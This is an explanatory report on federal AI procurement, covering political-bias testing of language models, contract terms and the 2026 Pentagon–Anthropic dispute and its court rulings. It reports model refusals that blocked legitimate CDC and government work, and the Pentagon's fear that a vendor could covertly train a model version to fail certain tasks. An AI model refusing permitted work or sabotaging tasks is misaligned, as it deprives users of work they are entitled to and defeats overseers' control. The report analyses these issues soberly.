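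Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already assume an anonymous questioner is a left-leaning academic. When asked what the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. This is suggestive but, as they acknowledge, a model's explanation of its answer can differ from what produced it. The models also had less room to move left than right. The shift appeared in all six models, so it is much better established than its cause.

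The finding means that a quiz given to a model without a system prompt may not predict how the model will behave once an agency uses it. Agencies normally add a system prompt that describes the users, and that description could change the model's answers.

Researchers can make questionnaires more realistic by using real political decisions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) asked models how they would vote on motions and compared the answers with the votes of actual parties. The models' answers were left-leaning or centrist. This comparison makes the scores easy to interpret, but officials rarely need a chatbot to vote on motions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly criticizes multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of everyday use.

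### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the tester picks a disputed topic and gives the model two tasks that differ only in the side they favour, such as writing a persuasive essay for stricter gun laws and writing one against them. A grader then compares the two answers for depth, evidence and willingness to help. The score is the share of pairs in which the model treated both sides alike.

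The best-known version of this test comes from a vendor, Anthropic. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results on 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66.

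Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish such results, and it did so while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). It also ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. In its favour, Anthropic did not rank its own models first, and it released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. However, any developer can now use these to train a model to pass.

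Paired prompts test whether a model treats both sides equally, so they can miss faults that affect both. A model may look even-handed if it gives two vague answers, or if it argues as well for a false claim as for a true one. Anthropic's test also covers mostly American topics, gives them all the same weight and stops after one answer, although a slant may appear only later in a conversation.

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried to detect vague answers. They chose 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each topic. One score, Sentiment Consistency, compares the rhetoric in the two answers. The other, Helpfulness Consistency, rates how fully the model answered. Constant hedging raises the first score and lowers the second, while eagerly arguing whatever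 the user wants has the opposite effect.

In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity as a religion and wrote a long critique. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular laws and movements instead. Neither answer looks very odd alone, but the difference is obvious when a reader sees both.

The name Helpfulness Consistency is misleading, because the grader scores each answer separately and the researchers average the results. A model that helped everyone moderately could therefore get the same score as one that helped only the left. A buyer should ask for separate scores for left-coded and right-coded requests.

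### Ratings by people of both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models from eight companies. They showed people the models' answers to 30 political questions, two at a time and without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

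Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. An agency that buys a model can add such an instruction itself at almost no cost.

The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of the study. If only Republicans had seen a left-wing slant, their own politics might have explained it. But the study measures what people perceive, not what companies intended, as the researchers told Fox News Digital (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Fox Business). People can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, or a bland answer for a fair one. The researchers made the first mistake less likely by choosing questions whose answers depend mostly on values.

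Human ratings also take time and money. An agency could not repeat a study of 10,000 people whenever a vendor updated its model, so it would do better to use a smaller panel to check an automated test.

### Grading by another model

Most recent tests use one model to grade another, because no team could read thousands of essays after every update. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an equally charged conservative one, with a neutral one in the middle.

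GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political emotions
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones. That may reflect the questions as much as the models, since nobody can write a liberal and a conservative question about the border that are provocative to exactly the same degree.

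OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed signs of bias. This reveals little about bias in political answers, because the total also includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were political, for example, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to a tenth of political responses.

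In this test OpenAI, like Anthropic, used its own model to grade its own products, and it based the standard on its published rules for how its models should behave. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the president's order. A company facing that uncertainty has an interest in offering a definition of neutrality that its own products meet.

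Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of individual judgments about even-handedness in Anthropic's test, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. Two models may agree because both are right or because they learned the same habits from similar text. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to label the slant of news articles and found that they often called neutral articles left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2 per cent of far-right content. A grader with that weakness could overlook extremism on one side.

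The remaining disagreements between graders can also mostly concern one model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs of answers in which one was polite but didn't do the task, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Changing the grader affected Llama 4's score the most.

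A model that labels answers may also favour those written in its own style. GPT-4o came closest to the desired behaviour in a small test by Fisher and colleagues, but it had also labelled the answers. People checked a sample of its labels, and agreement was 75 per cent, low enough that this bias could have affected the result.

### Scores for newer models

In May 2026, Phan and colleagues published the year's best independent comparison. The table gives the percentage scores of six commercial and open models; higher is better.

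| Model | Average | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5 | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0 | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4 | 25.2 | 71.5 |

Gemini scores better than GPT-5.5 on rhetoric but worse on helpfulness, so a buyer could justify choosing either model by citing the measure that favors it. The two Grok models, from the same company, rank first and last.

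The study is independent only with some qualifications. The researchers were also promoting a training method, and the small model they trained with it beat every other model on their measures. GPT-5.5 graded the models, including itself, although the ranking held when other models did the grading. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director and a co-author, has advised xAI, but one of xAI's Grok models came last, so the results do not obviously favour the company.

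Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's prompt pairs on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 90 and Grok 4.3 scored 53. Six months earlier, Grok 4 had scored 96 in Anthropic's run. A stricter grader probably does not explain most of Grok's drop, because Google's score fell by only six points between the two runs and OpenAI's rose by one. The cause could be the newer version of Grok or a difference in set-up, since Anthropic had used Grok's system prompt.

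Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, has more recent vendor figures. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model sold with two levels of safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3 per cent of pairs, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 per cent of requests, down from 5.1 per cent. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories and for persuasion. A Claude model again did the grading. Scores this close to 100 also make it hard to tell good models apart.

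Vendors have released newer models since, so even these figures do not establish which of the products on sale in December 2026 is the most neutral. An agency that wants to know has to run its own test.

### Why a two-point lead should not win a contract

Suppose an agency tests two models on 500 prompt pairs. Model A is even-handed in 470 of them, or 94 per cent, and model B in 480, or 96 per cent. A different 500 pairs on the same subjects would probably have given both models slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a share *p* of *n* pairs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.06 percentage points for A and 0.88 for B.

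The standard error of the gap is √(1.06² + 0.88²), or 1.38 points, so B's two-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally even-handed models would show a gap at least that large by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they conclude that two models differ, and a two-point gap would reach that level only with more than 900 pairs.

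This calculation treats every result as independent. Since both models answered the same pairs, the agency can learn more by comparing them pair by pair. If A failed on every pair that B failed and on ten others, the gap would be about three standard errors. But the agency learns less from nine prompts about abortion than from nine about different subjects, which makes the result less certain. Even if the lead is real, it is ten pairs in 500, and a difference in price or quality could easily matter more.

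The choice of topics could also reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of questions about race and elections. Suppose half of the 500 pairs are economic and half are social. A is even-handed in 98 per cent of the economic pairs and 90 per cent of the social ones, and B in 94 and 98 per cent. A would score higher than B overall if economic pairs made up more than two-thirds of the test.

The choice of grader could also change which model scores higher. If 20 of A's 30 failures, but only five of B's 20, were polite answers that avoided the task, a grader that passed such answers, as GPT-5 sometimes did, would give A 98 per cent and B 97. An official could try several graders and report only the one that favoured the model they wanted.

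### What is public about GSA's tests

GSA offers federal agencies an "SI Evaluation Suite" through its USAi platform, for a platform fee plus the cost of using the models. GSA's buying page does not list the suite's questions, graders or pass marks, so agencies cannot tell from the page whether the suite measures political slant. GSA also advises agencies to try products in a test environment, starting with a small group of users, before making a large purchase.

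The clearest public account of how GSA approves models came in August 2025, when Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the agency approved "model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets". The month before, a public code repository that mentioned GSA's work with Grok disappeared from view after FedScoop asked about it.

Approving whole families of models saves time, but models in the same family can behave very differently. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 are 19 points apart in the table above. If GSA still approves families, a pass for one version may be little evidence about the next.

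### What to settle before the bids arrive

An agency should write the test plan before officials know who is bidding, because after that every choice about the test could favor a bidder. It should also put a dated copy of the plan in the contract file.

The test plan should list the topics and their weights. The agency can draw topics from the work its staff do and add disputes from both parties' platforms. Reviewers from each party can check that the paired questions are equivalent. The agency should publish the topics and weights but keep the questions secret until after it awards the contract, then write new ones for the next purchase. It should also test each model as staff will use it, with the agency's own system prompt, over several turns, and with users who mention different political views.

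Choosing graders is harder because the companies likely to bid also make the best ones. One solution is to use at least two models from different developers, hide the name of the model being tested, and exclude each grader's grades for its own developer's products. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans should then read a random sample of pairs, plus every pair on which the graders disagree.

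A pass mark is better than a ranking. The agency could, for instance, require a model to score above 90 per cent after subtracting two standard errors. Models A and B would both pass, with adjusted scores of about 92 and 94 per cent, and the agency could choose between them on price and quality. Accuracy should have its own pass mark, so that a model cannot make up for false answers with balanced ones.

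A bidder should not run the test, just as a vendor should not write the specification it competes to meet. The agency's political leaders should not run it either. Career staff or an outside laboratory with no stake in the bidders could run it, and the plan should name who will. If GSA runs one test for every agency, outsiders need to be able to check it.

The contract should require a new test whenever the vendor changes the model or its standing instructions, and at fixed intervals in case the agency misses a change. Part of each retest should repeat the old questions, so that a change in the score on that part reflects a change in the model rather than different questions.

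Soon after the award, the agency should publish every bidder's scores by topic, with the margins of error, the graders' instructions and the old questions. A losing vendor could then rerun the test and check whether it had failed for the stated reason.

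## Agreeing terms of use and excluding a vendor

Once a model has passed its tests, the agency and the vendor must agree on what officials may use it for. AI developers publish usage policies that forbid certain uses, and the government sometimes wants a use that is forbidden. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on two such limits. The dispute led to a presidential order against the company and two lawsuits, and the two courts disagreed about whether the government was protecting itself or punishing a critic.

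### Who sets the limits

An agency can accept the vendor's policy or negotiate a few exceptions to a broad permission. It can also insist on an any-lawful-use term, which lets it use the model for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's policy prohibits.

Accepting the vendor's policy makes sense because the developer usually knows best where its model fails, and because the law may be out of date. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A standard policy also leaves little room for private bargains, since the vendor offers the same terms to officials it likes and officials it dislikes. But a policy written for the public can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed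 the problem.

An any-lawful-use term leaves decisions about how the military uses a model to people whom voters can remove, rather than to an AI company's unelected chief executive. Congress and the courts also limit what the military may do. The term is simpler to follow, because the Pentagon uses models from several companies and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot check each company's policy. Its main weakness is that the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, so outsiders may not learn of a doubtful use for years. The term also cannot make a model reliable at a task it does badly.

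Negotiated exceptions suit a buyer and seller who disagree about only a few uses. Both sides sign the limits, and the agency can use the model for everything else. Whether this works depends on who decides which uses are off limits, and what happens if the two sides disagree in an emergency. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. If that was the offer, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse it. The standard disputes clause in US government contracts already requires contractors to keep working while they argue over a claim. An AI agreement could likewise bar the vendor from cutting off service during an operation and require the two sides to settle the dispute afterwards.

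GSA tried to bring the any-lawful-use term to civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft clause would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's model for any lawful government purpose. Suppliers objected, and GSA removed the licence from its June draft. Most civilian agencies would have gained little from the licence, because a benefits office, for example, rarely needs a use that a developer forbids. But it would have made every vendor choose between enforcing its own usage policy and selling to a very large customer.

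### The lawful ways to stop buying

If talks fail, an agency can stop doing business with a vendor in several ways. The more a method harms the company, the more the government normally has to prove.

| Route | What the government must find | Procedure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing | Nothing | Whatever notice the contract requires | One contract |
| Termination for convenience | That ending the contract is in its interest | Written notice, and payment for work done and reasonable costs | One contract |
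| Termination for default | That the vendor broke the contract | Usually a notice and time to fix the fault | One contract |
| Suspension | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct and an immediate need to act | Prompt notice, then 30 days to respond | New contracts at all agencies, usually for up to a year |
| Debarment | A serious cause, such as fraud, on the balance of the evidence | Notice with reasons, 30 days to respond and a hearing on disputed facts | New contracts at all agencies, usually for up to three years |
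| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, with no milder remedy reasonably available | Consultation, a risk assessment, a written decision and notice to Congress | The Pentagon's national security systems |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | A risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate information technology, with no milder remedy reasonably available | A joint recommendation by senior officials, notice to the vendor with 30 days to respond, a written decision and notice to Congress | The purchases that the agency names |

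An agency that just wants a different product needs only the first two routes. Courts rarely overturn a termination for convenience unless the company proves bad faith. Suspension and debarment are much more damaging, and federal rules allow them only to protect the government, not to punish a company.

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's products could endanger national security systems. Congress created the section 3252 power in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies would slip counterfeit or malicious parts into military computers. The law does not let the defence secretary exclude a company from other agencies' contracts or make contractors stop doing unrelated business with it.

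Section 4713 dates from 2018 and gives similar powers to the heads of all executive agencies. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and give the vendor notice later. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls the power "rarely used". The difference between "adversary" and "any person" matters a great deal to an American company that has openly refused a contract term.

The government may not use any of these routes to retaliate for protected speech. The Supreme Court's *Umbehr* decision, about the Kansas rubbish haulier, protects contractors who criticise officials. On the same day in 1996, the Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*. A towing company said an Illinois city had dropped it from the city's list of towing firms because the company's owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The Court held that a city cannot demand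 political loyalty from a contractor unless loyalty is a reasonable requirement for the work.

An AI company that lost business for refusing to donate to a politician could rely on *O'Hare*. Anthropic lost business after a public dispute, so its case is closer to *Umbehr*, under which courts also weigh the government's needs as a buyer.

### How the talks with Anthropic failed

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Neither side contested most of the facts that follow.

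US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

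In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

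The argument became public in January 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a term allowing any lawful use. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. News reports described both sides' positions, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks.

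Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

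At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and promised a change to "a better and more patriotic service".

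GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and others cut off access within about a week. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the order, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). OpenAI published extracts from the agreement and amended it a few days later, after criticism.

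| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as published |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, but not "all lawful uses" | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, compliance with existing surveillance law; after the amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The models may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
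| Technical control | None once the Pentagon has installed the model | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety systems and cleared staff involved |

After the amendment, the two companies were close on surveillance, at least on paper. They remained further apart on weapons, because Pentagon policy permits some autonomous weapons after senior officials review them. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud would keep them out of such weapons anyway.

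Within days of its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a similar surveillance limit from OpenAI, which makes the break harder to explain by that limit alone. But OpenAI conceded the principle the Pentagon cared about most by agreeing to a general permission for lawful use and setting its limits within it, whereas Anthropic wanted the right to forbid some lawful uses.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety terms of OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He said that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone. OpenAI said that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Amodei wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost its largest government customer to OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of the Pentagon's motives. There is no public evidence that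 the donation by OpenAI's president to Trump's super PAC affected the deal.

### The designations

On Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic. It was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March. He also designated the company under section 4713 that day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the section 3252 letter later that day.

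Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges to such designations go directly to that court.

### The government's case

The government argued that the military has to control its own tools, because a commander who gives a lawful order needs to know that the software will carry it out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over such decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military cannot base its plans on an essential supplier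 that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The Pentagon also considered Anthropic an unreliable supplier. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it checks hardware. A company with strong views about war could train a new version to fail at certain tasks, and testers might miss it. If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude, the model could still reach its systems inside other contractors' products. The danger was greater because the department had depended on a single AI vendor in its classified systems, as Michael later said in remarks quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

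Michael's last point was about Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, used confidential talks for publicity, and questioned the use of Claude while a military operation was under way. Any buyer may judge a supplier by how it negotiates. A supplier that questions one operation might refuse to support the next, and the Pentagon did not want to risk that during a war.

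### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for what it had said. Its two limits had been in the policy from the start, and its government customers had praised Claude until the dispute. Nobody in government had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the argument reached the press. When Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties, they attacked the company's politics and rhetoric. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model if it disliked the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

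The company also said it had no chance to defend itself before the government acted. It learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after suing. It could have corrected the most alarming claim in Michael's memo, that it might disable Claude during a battle. It cannot access a model that the Pentagon has installed, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

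Anthropic estimated that the penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. TechNet and three other trade associations argued in their *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the Pentagon had in effect debarred the company without following the debarment rules. The associations' members sell to the government, so they know the rules well and have an interest in the result, since they could face the same treatment.

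### The rulings in San Francisco

On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors. But she held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term.

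On reliability, Lin noted that the government's explanation had changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about updates to the model. The government eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version. Lin wrote that many other software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon had not shown why its own tests would not catch it.

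Michael's complaints about Anthropic's conduct helped the company's case. Its public statements were protected speech on a matter of public concern, and his memo gave its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. The government therefore had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin found that it had not proved this. She held that the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

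Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead. He was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and his investments in AI companies had already drawn criticism. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

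Two of Lin's inferences are weaker than the rest. She thought it inconsistent for Hegseth to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which treats a supplier as essential, and then call the company a danger. But a supplier can be both, because depending on a company you distrust is dangerous. She also thought Michael's "very close" email showed that he did not really fear the company, but he might have believed that the right contract would remove the risk. The government weakened that explanation by telling the court that Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever the contract said.

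Anthropic won only some of its claims. Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, move to other vendors, and end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

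### The rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning. On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The court also said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as urgent enough for the shortened procedure, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

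Lin's August ruling therefore left one designation in force. On 3 September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon's position was legally sound because Lin had not ruled on section 4713.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"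 and causing operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Did Anthropic pose a risk covered by the law? | No, because it was not a hidden saboteur | Yes |
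| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

Differences between the laws explain some of this. Section 4713 covers a risk from "any person", so the Pentagon did not need to call Anthropic an adversary. It also lets the Pentagon delay notice in an emergency. The actions also differed in scope. The majority did not have to explain why the housing finance regulator should stop using Claude, or why a military supplier should stop buying it for unrelated work.

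The two rulings also rely on different facts, and both may be right. Lin relied on evidence that nobody at Anthropic can access an installed model. The D.C. Circuit relied on restrictions built into the model, and a model can refuse a task because of its training without anyone at the company intervening. The Pentagon would still have to show that the military version refused tasks this way, since the refusals at the CDC involved the commercial version.

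The two courts' disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Anthropic had refused a contract term and criticised the government in the same few weeks. Lin made the government prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same penalties. The majority accepted that the government excluded Anthropic over the contract term, not over its support for AI regulation.

### Where things stand in December 2026

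On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would grant the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing more likely than usual.

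For now, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in work the designation covers. Contractors are probably free to use it for other work, since the government conceded in San Francisco that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban. Some may drop it anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

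Civilian agencies have gone back to Anthropic. The March injunction removed the legal barrier, and in April the company offered government partners its new Mythos model for defending computer systems. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the department as a whole called the company a security risk. In October GSA signed its discount agreement for Claude.

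### Telling a security judgement from a punishment

The scope of the penalty is the best sign of whether officials meant to punish the company, because they choose the scope themselves and anyone can compare it with the stated risk. If the risk is that a model will fail in battle, the government should remove that model from military systems. Fear of sabotage does not explain a permanent ban at every agency, or an order that suppliers stop all business with the company. By this measure, the posts of 27 February look much more like punishment than the section 4713 designation does.

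Officials who fear a supplier usually investigate before they decide. Trump and Hegseth announced their decision on a Friday, and Michael completed his analysis the following Monday. An emergency could justify deciding first, but Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. Replacing a model in classified systems takes time, so the delay does not prove that the fear was false, but it makes it harder to argue that there was no time to ask Anthropic for an answer before deciding.

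Some of the evidence supports the Pentagon. Hegseth's any-lawful-use rule applied to every AI vendor and came seven weeks before the break, so he did not invent the demand to trap Anthropic. A company's refusal to accept a general rule is an ordinary reason to stop buying from it. The insults are weaker evidence than they seem, because an official can despise a company and still have good grounds to drop it.

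The Pentagon and Anthropic had a real disagreement over a contract, but the government's first response went well beyond what that disagreement required. The section 4713 designation is the hardest part to judge because it is narrower than the first response and an appeals court has upheld it, yet Hegseth signed it in the same week, after the same dispute. It would be easier to judge with records showing whether the Pentagon considered milder measures, such as barring Claude only from weapons systems or telling contractors to remove it from certain products.

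One person in the industry told Nextgov/FCW in April that other vendors feared losing work over past decisions or public positions, "not because you've done a poor job". An agency can reduce that fear by deciding before negotiations what it will do if a vendor refuses a term, and recording that the same consequence applies to every vendor. If it later treats one company more harshly, it will have to explain what changed.

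## Auditing and challenging a purchase

After an agency signs a contract, outsiders can still ask whether politics affected the decision. In the United States, several bodies can review a purchase, but they differ in what they can see and what they can make the agency do. Many of the AI deals made in 2025 and 2026 cannot be reviewed by the strongest of these bodies.

### Who can check, and with what powers

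| Reviewer | Who can start a review | What it can get | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, hearing a protest | A company that bid or could have bid | The agency's evaluation file | Recommend a new evaluation, a new competition or an end to the contract |
| Court of Federal Claims | A company that bid or could have bid | The agency's file and, occasionally, testimony | Order the agency to stop or start again |
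| The agency's inspector general | The inspector general, often after a tip | The agency's records, and company documents by subpoena | Publish findings, recommend changes, refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Congress | A committee, though any member can write a letter | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Change the law, withhold money, ask the GAO for an audit |
| Office of Government Ethics (OGE) | OGE | Officials' financial disclosures and ethics agreements | Recommend discipline, refer suspected crimes |
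| Journalists and the public | Anyone | Contract data, disclosure forms and records released on request | Publish |

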